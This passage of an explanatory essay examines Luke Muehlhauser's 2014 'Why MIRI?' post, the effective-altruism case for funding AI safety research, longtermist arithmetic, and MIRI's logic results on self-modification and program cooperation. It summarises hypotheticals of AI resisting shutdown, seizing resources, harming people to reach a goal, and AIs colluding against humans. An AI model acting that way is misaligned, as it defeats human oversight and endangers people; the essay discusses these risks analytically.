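# Luke Muehlhauser's "Why MIRI?" and the case for funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

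## What does "Why MIRI?" argue, and for whom was it written?

"Why MIRI?" is a post of about 500 words that Luke Muehlhauser published on 20 April 2014 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. He directed MIRI at the time. He argues that research on making smarter-than-human artificial intelligence (AI) beneficial may be one of the most efficient ways to do good, and he ends by asking readers to fund that research or get involved. He introduced the post as a profile of MIRI for a forthcoming book on effective altruism.

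Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In December 2012 it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. It chose a broad name after researchers warned that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded "partisan" (MIRI, 2013). Muehlhauser somewhat reluctantly gave up a research position in 2011 when the board asked him to become executive director. In MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), he announced that he would leave on 1 June 2015 for a research post at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and that Nate Soares would succeed him.

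"Friendly AI" was the institute's own term. "Why MIRI?" opens by defining it by its effect, as smarter-than-human AI "with a positive impact", and closes with a call to design stably self-improving AIs that have desirable goals. The closing is nearer to the definition Muehlhauser had given a year earlier in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, "a stably self-improving AI with humane values", which describes the kind of machine to be built. Hardly anyone would object to an AI with good effects, but it is much more open to dispute whether the way to get one is to work out the theory of a self-improving machine in advance. Muehlhauser also simplifies the history when he writes that the institute began from the premise of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky founded it to speed up the development of AI and came to worry about the dangers afterwards.

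Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In their introduction to Ryan Carey's *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (2015), the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill trace it to a few separate groups. In 2006, members of the online community Less Wrong began discussing how people could correct their biases and so do more good. GiveWell began investigating charities in 2007, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, started in Oxford in 2009. Many in the movement reason in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

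By 2014 they also had a routine for comparing causes. The EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, credits it to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who developed it around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, a branch that looked for causes suited to very large donors. Its staff asked how important a problem was, how tractable (whether more work could be expected to bring progress) and how crowded (how many people and how much money were already at work on it). MIRI's staff knew this routine at first hand. On 5 March 2014, six weeks before the post, Katja Grace, a research assistant at MIRI, interviewed GiveWell's Alexander Berger and wrote down the questions, together with Berger's caveat that nobody could be certain these were the key criteria, though they seemed right intuitively. Late that year Owen Cotton-Barratt turned them into a formula:

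- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. The last factor can vary widely between fields. An extra $100,000 increases spending by 10% in a field that spends $1 million a year, but by 0.1% in one that spends $100 million.

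### The argument step by step

Muehlhauser counts three claims in "Why MIRI?" and then adds a closing paragraph with a further one. His third claim has three parts, so the whole comes to six premises:

1. Future people vastly outnumber people alive now. What matters most, in expectation, is therefore the trajectory, the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. Muehlhauser takes this from the philosopher Nick Beckstead.
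2. Smarter-than-human AI is humanity's strongest lever on that trajectory. If people handle it wisely, it could produce goods that last for billions of years; if they handle it badly, it could make humanity extinct. Here he cites *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that was then about to appear. A superintelligence is a machine much better than the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task.
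3. Friendly AI research is tractable. MIRI's researchers and workshop guests are making "clear conceptual progress" on open problems, such as how an AI could keep its original goals while it modifies its own code.
4. The research is urgent. Surveys of AI scientists, and MIRI's own estimates, put the arrival of smarter-than-human AI somewhere after 2050, or possibly earlier. Mathematics of this kind often takes several decades, and the machines may arrive with little warning.
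5. The research is uncrowded. Perhaps fewer than five people in the world do it full time.
6. Whatever altruists do for most of the beings who will ever live must largely reach them through the technical design of the first self-improving AIs. If humanity fails at that design, its other efforts are "moot".

The claims about future people and about AI as a lever together answer GiveWell's question about importance. Tractability and crowding are GiveWell's own terms for its other two questions. "Why MIRI?" adds urgency, which the argument needs because a donor could otherwise accept all the rest and still keep the money until AI was nearer and the problems were clearer.

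The closing premise is harder to fit into the argument. Muehlhauser grants that better altruism, better reasoning and better global coordination "will play a role in this story". But if global coordination helps to settle who builds the first such machines, and how carefully, then it is another way of working on the same problem, and a donor might prefer to fund it. The word "moot" also doesn't establish where the next dollar does most good. That depends on how much a dollar lowers the chance of failure, which the post doesn't estimate, even roughly.

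The case for MIRI also needs a reason to fund the institute in particular, since a donor might think Friendly AI research is excellent but give to someone else. In April 2014 this took little extra argument. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), published 18 days before the post, counted three full-time Friendly AI researchers on its staff, so if the world had fewer than five, most of them worked at MIRI.

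The post does not use the words "alignment" or "neglected". "Aligned AI" is now the usual term for what MIRI called Friendly AI, but MIRI's staff adopted it only that autumn. Drafts of their research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. "Neglected" has since replaced "uncrowded", including in *Strategic Cause Selection*, the current account of the method by Coefficient Giving, the funder that grew out of GiveWell Labs. Muehlhauser also names no critics in the post, not even GiveWell, which had declined to recommend the institute in 2012 and which he joined a year after the post.

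### The longer version of June 2013

He had been much more forthcoming about doubts ten months before. "Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism", which he wrote for MIRI's blog in June 2013, begins with almost the same sentence and rests on the same line from Beckstead. Muehlhauser offered it as a sketch to start a discussion. In a footnote he gave a formal version that Beckstead had suggested to him, without necessarily endorsing it:

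1. To a first approximation, only the future of humanity matters.
2. That future is far more sensitive to how machine intelligence unfolds than to anything else.
3. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence unfold better.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising route to that end.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

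Muehlhauser noted that Beckstead's doctoral thesis examines the case for the first step, and that much of Bostrom's book examines the case for the second. The third follows informally from those two. But the claim that Friendly AI research is the most promising route struck him as "the most dubious part of the argument, and the least explored".

He then listed what might defeat the argument. Someone might reject its moral assumptions, such as risk neutrality, on which a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand lives is worth as much as saving one life for certain. Our effects on the far future might not come almost entirely through machine superintelligence. Other work might also do more to influence how superintelligence develops, such as research on AI strategy, better technological forecasting, improvements to science in general, or spreading effective altruism and rationality. He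 also cautioned that Beckstead's reasoning does not automatically make existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) the top priority, since a small lasting improvement in values or social norms might be much easier to bring about. He disclosed that Yudkowsky was more confident than he was that MIRI should try to build a Friendly AI itself, and that they had compromised on bylaws under which MIRI would do so "as necessary".

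None of this is in the 2014 post. Where Beckstead's formal version claims that Friendly AI research is the *most promising* route, Muehlhauser claims that it is tractable, urgent and uncrowded. This is an improvement in one way, because the formal version gives no reasons for its weakest step and the post gives several. But the new claim is also weaker, since research can be tractable, urgent and uncrowded while something else, such as AI strategy, is all of these and also better value. The post leaves out the comparison that Muehlhauser had called dubious, but its conclusion still depends on it.

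A change of wording has a similar effect. In 2013 Muehlhauser considered whether our effects on the far future must pass "almost entirely" through our effects on the development of machine superintelligence, and listed this among the claims that might be false. In 2014 he asserted that they must "largely" pass through the technical design of the first self-improving AIs. "Largely" is more cautious, but "technical design" is much narrower than "development", which would include laws, institutions and the question of who builds the machines. The narrower term also describes the work MIRI did.

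The 500-word profile had no room for a page of footnotes, and Muehlhauser warned that he had left out "many important details". When he later reviewed 2014 for MIRI, he referred readers to both posts for the institute's reasons. Someone who read only the shorter post would not have learned which step of the argument he trusted least.

### The reprint in The Effective Altruism Handbook

The forthcoming book was almost certainly Carey's *Handbook*, which the Centre for Effective Altruism published in 2015 with the text as chapter 23. 80,000 Hours' *Announcing the effective altruism handbook* (2015) described the letters from organisations at the end of the book as new, though this one had been online for over a year. The text changed only slightly. The references to Beckstead and Bostrom moved into footnotes, one of which also cites the book's own chapter on preventing human extinction. "2nd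 half" became "second half", and the links at the end became printed web addresses. The *Handbook* kept the estimate of fewer than five researchers worldwide, although by spring 2015 MIRI alone had four and Muehlhauser was calling the field "much larger and healthier" than at the start of 2014.

The other six profiles in the book are of GiveWell, Giving What We Can, The Life You Can Save, 80,000 Hours, Charity Science and Animal Charity Evaluators, and several of them count their results. Giving What We Can reported over 900 members and nearly $7 million already donated. 80,000 Hours believed that it had significantly changed the career plans of more than 100 people for under $200,000. Charity Science, in the chapter just before MIRI's, urged altruists to "get out of our armchairs" and test their theories, because activities that sound sensible often fail. Muehlhauser had no comparable figures,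 and could hardly have had any for work at a theoretical stage, so he cited conceptual progress and a growing community of researchers. Singer and MacAskill had told readers in the introduction that the easiest way to start was a regular donation to one of GiveWell's top-recommended charities, so MIRI was asking for money from people whom the book had already directed to other charities.

### MIRI's turn to mathematics, and its donors

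MIRI had existed in the form Muehlhauser described for barely a year. Until 2012 it did research, ran the Singularity Summit and trained people in rationality. Singularity University then took over the Summit, and the training became a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Early in 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI's leaders decided to also spend less on public outreach and to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Muehlhauser gave the reasons in MIRI's strategy for that year. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do outreach, and MIRI could not match their prestige. Good research on AI strategy was hard to buy because very few people could do it. But a clearly stated mathematical problem could interest a mathematician who did not care about MIRI's mission. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, for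 example, commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Small workshops also cost only about $5,000 each. These were reasons to think MIRI could make progress on such problems, but they bear less directly on whether the problems were the ones that mattered most for safety.

MIRI needed money for the new programme and knew fairly well who was likely to give it. In the institute's review of its 2013 fundraising, Muehlhauser set a "stretch" goal of $1.7 million for the year from March 2014 and expected to spend more of his own time on fundraising. He had asked nearly all the donors who gave over $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across MIRI. About 35 answered, and 21 of them named Yudkowsky's blog posts. He wrote that MIRI still found it very difficult to win donors who had not already had long exposure to effective altruism, applied rationality or ideas about AI and existential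 risk, so it would keep looking for new donors within those circles. "Why MIRI?" suits such readers because it takes the wish to do as much good as possible for granted and goes straight to the claim that Friendly AI is a way to do it.

Five days after the post, MIRI (2014) announced that it would take part in Silicon Valley Gives, a one-day drive for local charities on 6 May, with over $250,000 in matching funds and prizes. Nothing in the announcement connects the drive with the post, and Muehlhauser's only stated purpose for the text was the book. MIRI (2014) did use the post for fundraising in July, when it opened a matching drive with $200,000 from Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall, and referred readers unfamiliar with its mission to "Why MIRI?".

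MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014. About $400,000 came from a summer drive, including matching funds, and about $200,000 from a similar winter drive. Silicon Valley Gives brought in about $175,000, including about $63,000 in prizes and matching funds from people who would not normally have given to MIRI. The Thiel Foundation gave about $150,000, on top of $100,000 in matching funds for the winter drive, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave about $105,000. The total was slightly below that of 2013, when McCaleb gave about $525,000 in a single gift. Muehlhauser conceded that the 2014 total fell far short of the original goal, but added that soon after setting the goal, MIRI had decided to prioritize recruiting researchers over raising money.

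## Why give to AI research rather than to people alive today?

A donor who read "Why MIRI?" could have bought nets that protect people from malaria instead of giving the money to MIRI. Those people are alive now, and researchers have measured how well the nets work. Muehlhauser's case for AI research begins with the far larger number of people who might live later. He relied on Nick Beckstead for this part of the case. Beckstead finished a philosophy doctorate at Rutgers University in 2013 and had also been a summer research analyst at GiveWell.

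### Beckstead's thesis

The sentence Muehlhauser quotes about our descendants' "general trajectory" is the thesis of Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead argues that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, so the expected value of the future is astronomically great. He also argues that some things people can do now would change the future by "not-ridiculously-small" amounts, and he counts making it one millionth better as enough. He uses "humanity" to mean any valuable successors, whether or not they belong to our species.

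Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and Beckstead thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that our descendants last that long below 1%. If they do, he gives at least another 1% to the possibility that they settle planets around other stars and survive for 100 trillion years, until the last stars burn out. Multiplying 1% by 1% by 100 trillion years gives 10 billion expected years. To turn years into value, he divides history into long periods, such as centuries, and makes four assumptions:

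- **Period Independence:** how much a good period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods.
- **Additionality:** a period in which people live good lives is better than one in which nothing of value happens.
- **Temporal Impartiality:** the value of a period does not depend on when it occurs.
- **Risk Neutrality:** an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

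He also assumes that future centuries will on average go at least as well as this one. On these assumptions, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. That is 100 times as good as making the present century go twice as well, ignoring any side effects of that improvement.

People who dispute the thesis often reject Additionality. On a strict "person-affecting" view, creating someone with a good life is not good in itself, because nobody would have missed out if that person had never existed. Beckstead replies that on this view human extinction would hardly matter, except for its effect on people already alive. A moderate version, which gives future people less weight, doesn't change his conclusion unless the weight is tiny, because there could be so many future people. Others reject Period Independence and think that additional good centuries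 eventually add little or nothing. Beckstead answers with a story in which world leaders decide to build an asteroid defence and then learn that a vast and happy civilisation existed in the distant past. He thinks it would be odd if this news made the defence less worth building. In Muehlhauser's interview with him for MIRI, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), he said that his case could be rebutted by a strict person-affecting view, a cap on the total value of the future or a very sharp decline in the value of extra centuries, but that he found all of these less plausible than the alternatives.

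Beckstead is less comfortable with Risk Neutrality. The simplest assumptions that support his thesis also imply what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. But denying fanaticism conflicts with other principles that seem obvious. He offers no solution and recommends that we keep using our inconsistent principles "tastefully". He also calls his arguments highly speculative and says he does not have great confidence in the thesis. Muehlhauser introduces the thesis with "we think that" in his post for MIRI and doesn't mention either warning.

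Muehlhauser acknowledged in 2013 that Beckstead's thesis does not by itself make existential risk the priority, since smaller lasting improvements might be easier to achieve. Ordinary good works may also have large side effects on the far future. Beckstead gives a deliberately rough calculation, which supposes that the next century carries a 1% chance of war between nuclear powers, that such a war has a 1% chance of becoming a major nuclear war, and that a major nuclear war has a 1% chance of causing extinction. If the world developed a year faster and so lowered the chance of war by a hundredth, it would gain 100 expected years of civilisation. He allows that someone else's estimate might show a loss of 100 years, but doubts that the effects cancel out. He writes that nobody knows whether the best ways to shape the far future are narrow, like deflecting asteroids, or broad, like better education.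 His thesis therefore needs a further claim about AI before it favours AI research over malaria nets.

### How small a reduction in risk would be enough?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a donor has $1 million. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life, so nets would save 200 lives. Suppose also that the future holds 10^16 lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached this figure by imagining a billion people on Earth at any time for a billion years, each living for a century. The same $1 million spent on AI research then matches the nets if it lowers the probability of extinction by *p*, where

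*p* × 10^16 = 200, so *p* = 2 in 10^14, or one in 50 trillion.

This threshold is so low that a donor could be nearly certain that MIRI will achieve nothing and still prefer it to nets. But no trial or track record could show whether a grant lowers the risk by 2 in 10^14 or by 2 in 10^17, and in the second case the nets would be a thousand times better. It is also hard to rule out that the grant slightly raises the risk, for instance because some of the research helps people build dangerous AI sooner. Nets, too, may change the risk of extinction by far more than 2 in 10^14 in either direction, because they make people healthier and richer. A donor who accepts the arithmetic therefore can't value the nets only at the 200 lives they save, and has to compare two effects on the far future that nobody has measured.

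Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, disputes the figure of 10^16. He grants for the sake of argument that it is good to add happy people to the world, but argues that preventing extinction this century does not secure a billion years of human life, because our descendants will face new dangers in every later century. For humanity to have one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, the risk would have to fall to roughly one or two in a million per century. Many of the philosophers who stress existential risk put it at 15–20% for this century alone. If it stayed at 20%, surviving this century would give humanity only about five centuries in expectation, counting this one. With Bostrom's population, that comes to 5 billion lives. To match the nets, the donor's $1 million would then have to lower this century's risk by 4 in 100 million, which is two million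 times the earlier threshold.

Thorstad similarly corrects a published estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of reducing the risk of a biological catastrophe. In one of their models, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, Thorstad's correction raises that to $7,100 to $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best work in global health. If the total risk is 1%, the original figures barely change. So the far-future case for reducing any one danger gets weaker the more dangerous someone thinks the world will remain.

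The case still holds if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis and mostly sets it aside in this paper. Beckstead's and Muehlhauser's arguments both require something like it. Beckstead argues that settling many planets would make total destruction much less likely. Muehlhauser writes that well-handled AI could produce goods that last for billions of years, which implies that it would also end, or nearly end, the other dangers. His claim about the far future therefore depends partly on his claim about AI.

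Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill made the best-known later case for the premise in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Strong longtermism is roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill say that people can reach this view from many more ethical and empirical starting points than Bostrom or Beckstead had used. Thorstad reports their estimate that efforts to detect dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s cost an expected fourteen cents per life saved. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and can find most of those nearby. Donors to AI research have no comparable record, and a broader moral foundation does not make the probabilities easier to estimate.

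### The conversation of January 2014

On 16 January 2014, three months before the post, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell to discuss existential risk. Karnofsky wrote a summary, which the other two edited for MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), shows that the three agreed on a lot. Karnofsky doubted that the far future was worth a vast number of lives, but assumed it was for part of the discussion to see what followed.

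Karnofsky asked Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky whether neglectedness was a major part of their reason for working on existential risk. "I think it is for me," Muehlhauser said. Yudkowsky answered that particular large risks looked very neglected, but that even this was not enough to make the case. Karnofsky then complained that many people had told him existential risk was clearly the most important cause and had cited Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) as their reason. The essay argues that utilitarians should above all maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. But it does not discuss whether existential risk is neglected, and without knowing that, nobody can say where the next dollar should go. Yudkowsky agreed that such reasoning "can't possibly be right", since at some level of spending on existential risk the next donation should go to malaria nets or something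 else. He reread the essay and found no errors, but thought everyone would now wish that Bostrom had added a caveat.

"Why MIRI?" includes the step that Karnofsky found missing from other people's reasoning. After discussing the far future and AI, Muehlhauser argues that the research is tractable, urgent and uncrowded. He may have had the conversation in mind, but he does not mention it, and MIRI's staff were already familiar with GiveWell's questions.

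Karnofsky also defended ordinary good works. "The track record of visualizing where it's all going is really bad," he said, while the record of simply doing good was very good. People who made others healthier and richer had brought civilisation this far without planning it, and a richer world could support more people who notice strange new problems. He gave MIRI as an example. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky accepted most of this, but worried that economic growth speeds up work on AI more than work on its safety, because many teams can work on AI in parallel while safety research has to proceed step by step. They were much less sure of this than of their other claims about AI. Karnofsky conceded that his reasoning fails if someone has found a specific risk and a specific plan for addressing it. He also thought existential risks were "a great opportunity" for donors and received far too little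 funding. He disagreed with MIRI mostly about whether its staff knew as much about the future as they thought.

They agreed even more closely about small probabilities. "Pascal's mugging" is Yudkowsky's name for the mistake of letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff decide what to do. When Karnofsky criticised MIRI, people often answered "yeah, but if there's even a chance…", and the conversation ended there. He thought it absurd to go from having no idea whether something will happen to giving it at least one chance in a thousand. Beckstead defends his two figures of 1% with much the same reasoning, saying that a lower number would be overconfident.

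All three rejected multiplying huge utilities by small probabilities, but they didn't agree on what should replace it. Karnofsky preferred to divide his attention among plausible views of the world, so that the view with the biggest number would not automatically determine his choices. Yudkowsky objected with the example of a lottery ticket that pays its buyer $1 but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing someone else $1 million. Each ticket does $10 of expected harm for a $1 gain, but he thought that altruists who followed Karnofsky's rule would buy every ticket. Karnofsky disagreed, partly because he would base decisions on large numbers when the estimates behind them were robust.

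He also suspected that he did not value the future in proportion to the number of lives in it. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. He very much wanted the dirt, which stands for present suffering, cleaned off, but was unsure how much better a larger painting would be. Beckstead later restated his argument in an article for the Global Priorities Project, which took as a premise that the importance of shaping the long-term future rises roughly in line with the expected number of people in it. Someone who shares Karnofsky's intuition would reject that premise, and a larger estimate of how many people there could be would probably not change their mind.

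Whether MIRI's own case was a Pascal's mugging depends on whether the small probability is that of the danger itself or that of one donation averting it. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he considered AI to be more than 50% of the probability rather than a remote risk. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) states that the institute would turn to other projects if it thought the danger very unlikely, and that nobody should donate "just in case". It also quotes Yudkowsky's 2013 remark that when success requires a large effort, a single dollar can only make it very slightly more probable. Suppose, again for illustration, that $1 billion of research would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point and that every dollar helped equally. Then $1 million would lower it by one in 100,000. That is also small, but a donor can examine it by asking whether AI is dangerous and whether a large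 research programme would help. This seems a good answer to the charge, but Muehlhauser did not give it in "Why MIRI?". He says there only that AI handled poorly "could" make humanity extinct, which is consistent with a probability of one half or of one in 50 trillion.

### Must the future pass through AI?

Muehlhauser explained the second premise more fully in his June 2013 post for MIRI. He thought machine superintelligence was probably inevitable unless a catastrophe halted science first, and that its values would then override every other trend. He compared the situation to launching a probe that will settle distant solar systems just before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach forever. Events on Earth would make a difference to those solar systems only if they affected the contents of the probe.

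The comparison assumes that there is a single launch and nobody can correct the probe afterwards. If people could repair or replace the first superintelligent machines, or if many such machines shared power with human institutions, later decisions would matter too. The comparison also doesn't favor technical research over other work, since the contents of a probe depend partly on who pays its engineers and who can cancel the launch.

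Karnofsky did not accept the premise as Muehlhauser meant it. In the transcript published by Open Philanthropy, he described progress towards the stars as a series of steps, one of which, he said, was probably AI with general abilities like a human's. He thought such AI was "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing". Yudkowsky expected the routes to both a great future and ruin to pass through some event unlike anything in the present economy. When Yudkowsky asked whether their different pictures of AI could explain the whole disagreement, Karnofsky said it was possible.

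"Why MIRI?" cannot settle this question, because Muehlhauser does not explain why superintelligence would be dangerous if nobody did research on Friendly AI. He leaves that to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that most goals would give a machine reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. A machine that gained a decisive lead could then pursue a goal that has no place for people.

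Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor, supplied a short version in 2015 in MIRI's *Four Background Claims*, which lists "Why MIRI?" as a related post. Soares claims that:

1. humans have a general ability to solve problems across very different domains;
2. AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans;
3. if they do, their decisions will shape the future;
4. they will not be beneficial by default.

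Soares is least certain of the claim that AI decisions will shape the future. A machine built to collect stamps would at first have good reason to earn money and trade with people, and a sceptic might expect competition to keep it trading. Soares answers that groups with better technology have often dominated their rivals, and that a machine could gain such a lead if it did science faster than humanity. It might then take the resources it wanted without trading.

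Muehlhauser considers the objection that humans became more peaceful as they became smarter, and that AI will likewise get better at acting on our values. He replies that a machine may understand what people want and still not act on it. If it chooses actions by predicting which will lead to a cure for cancer, it will judge any change to its own goals the same way, so it will keep the goal it has. The shortest path to a cure might involve kidnapping people for experiments and resisting anyone who tried to interfere. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but it doesn't show how likely bad behaviour is. That depends on how hard it is to give a machine the right goals.

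Soares also writes that computers do exactly what people programmed them to do. This describes current AI systems poorly, since developers mostly train them on examples and feedback instead of writing out their goals. The version of the argument in MIRI's 2016 fundraising appeal on the EA Forum relies less on this claim. In that version, any objectives people assign to an advanced AI will probably match their real ones only imperfectly, and a very capable system could then have incentives that conflict catastrophically with what people want.

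### Does the case need the far future?

None of the four claims in the 2016 appeal mentions future generations, and a donor who cares only about people alive today could accept them all. If AI might kill all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the illustrative $1 million would need to lower that risk by 2.5 in 100 million to match the 200 lives it could save through nets. This is close to the threshold that follows from a constant 20% risk per century and a population of a billion. A research programme costing $1 billion would need to lower the risk by one in 40,000. Someone who believes that such a programme would reduce the risk from 10% to 9.9% would value it 40 times as much as the same money spent on nets, even on a strict person-affecting view.

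These figures slightly overstate the case for AI research, because malaria nets mostly save young children, who would otherwise lose more years of life than the average victim of extinction. They also depend on the danger coming soon. In 2014 MIRI thought smarter-than-human AI might arrive before 2050 but expected it later, by which time many of its donors would have died of other causes. Donors who consider the danger distant or very improbable still need Beckstead's thesis to prefer AI research to nets, and have to accept the uncertain arithmetic that comes with it. Those who think the danger is likely within a few decades don't need the thesis, but they do need evidence for that probability and some reason to think that research would reduce it.

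## Could theoretical research on safe AI design make progress?

In his post for MIRI, Muehlhauser called Friendly AI research tractable and gave three examples of its open problems: how an AI could keep its goals while rewriting its own code, how people could load desirable goals into such an AI, and how to ensure that advanced AIs cooperate with each other and with modified versions of themselves. Researchers could make progress on mathematical versions of these questions without making any real machine safer. By April 2014 MIRI had made some mathematical progress, but it was much harder to tell whether the results would apply to the machines people would build, and the critics mostly doubted that they would.

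### Keeping goals through self-modification

Imagine a machine that acts only after proving that the action is safe. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It could build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The successor seems just as safe as the original, but the original can't prove this in general. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 paper for MIRI and called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

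Write □S for "T proves S". By reading its successor's code, the machine can prove that the successor will take an action only if □S, where S is the statement that the action is safe. To conclude that the action really will be safe, it also has to prove □S → S. This looks harmless, because anyone who relies on T presumably thinks that whatever T proves is true. But by Löb's theorem of 1955, T can prove □S → S only if it can already prove S. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

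1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to □L → S ("if T proves L, then S").
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L → S. It can check its own proof of L, so it proves □L, and therefore S. T can formalise this whole argument, so it proves □L → □S.
3. Now suppose that T proves □S → S. Together with □L → □S, this gives □L → S.
4. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. It can check that proof, which gives □L, and so it proves S.

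A machine that could prove □S → S for every possible action could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. The machine could instead check each of its successor's proofs before the successor acts, but then the successor could act no faster than the machine could check.

One solution is to give the successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation would then be worse at mathematics than the one before, and after finitely many generations the axioms could not be weakened further. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found other solutions, with odd side effects. In one, the machine's system proves that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. The mathematician Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), found the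 problem manageable if the second machine may only think while the first acts, but much harder if the second may act too.

The obstacle also arises outside MIRI's set-up. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it for the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on, and proposes two logics that avoid it. But the obstacle affects only reasoners that follow rules like those of the standard logics. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from systems based on logic to ones based on statistical learning. A system that learns from data has no proof that its actions are safe, so it does not need to prove □S → S.

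### Cooperation between programs

Löb's theorem is an obstacle to self-modification, but it helps with cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, studies a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code.

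Earlier researchers had found that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself. But this cooperation is fragile, since adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect. A program could try simulating its opponent instead, but two such programs would simulate each other simulating each other and never finish. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

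Suppose that two FairBots meet. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does, and read □ as "Peano arithmetic proves". Then:

1. By the programs' definitions, □B → A and □A → B.
2. So if □A and □B both hold, A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" also gives a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

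Both programs can find this proof, so both cooperate. They don't both defect, though that would have seemed just as consistent, because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation and not on proofs of defection. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it does cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could have gained more by defecting. The paper corrects this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates.

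This result answers part of Muehlhauser's question about modified versions, since two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers wrote them in different languages or gave them somewhat different axioms. Real computers cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but Andrew Critch extended the result to programs with limited computing power in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). The machine-learning paper *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation again in an appendix. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues used the proof-checking language Lean to check the theory for programs with limited resources, and solved one of the theory's open problems.

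The theorem shows that rational-looking programs can cooperate in a single game without a history or an outside enforcer, but not that advanced AIs will. A FairBot is a few lines of code whose behaviour follows from its definition, whereas a modern AI model is a neural network with billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to prove much about what it will do. Two companies' AIs also usually wouldn't see each other's code. Cooperation between programs isn't necessarily good for anyone else, since two harmful AIs could use the same method to cooperate against people.

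### Loading desirable goals

Löb's theorem does not address which goals an AI should have. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser argued about this on 27 October 2013 with Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The participants agreed on a summary of their differences, which MIRI published with a 62-page transcript.

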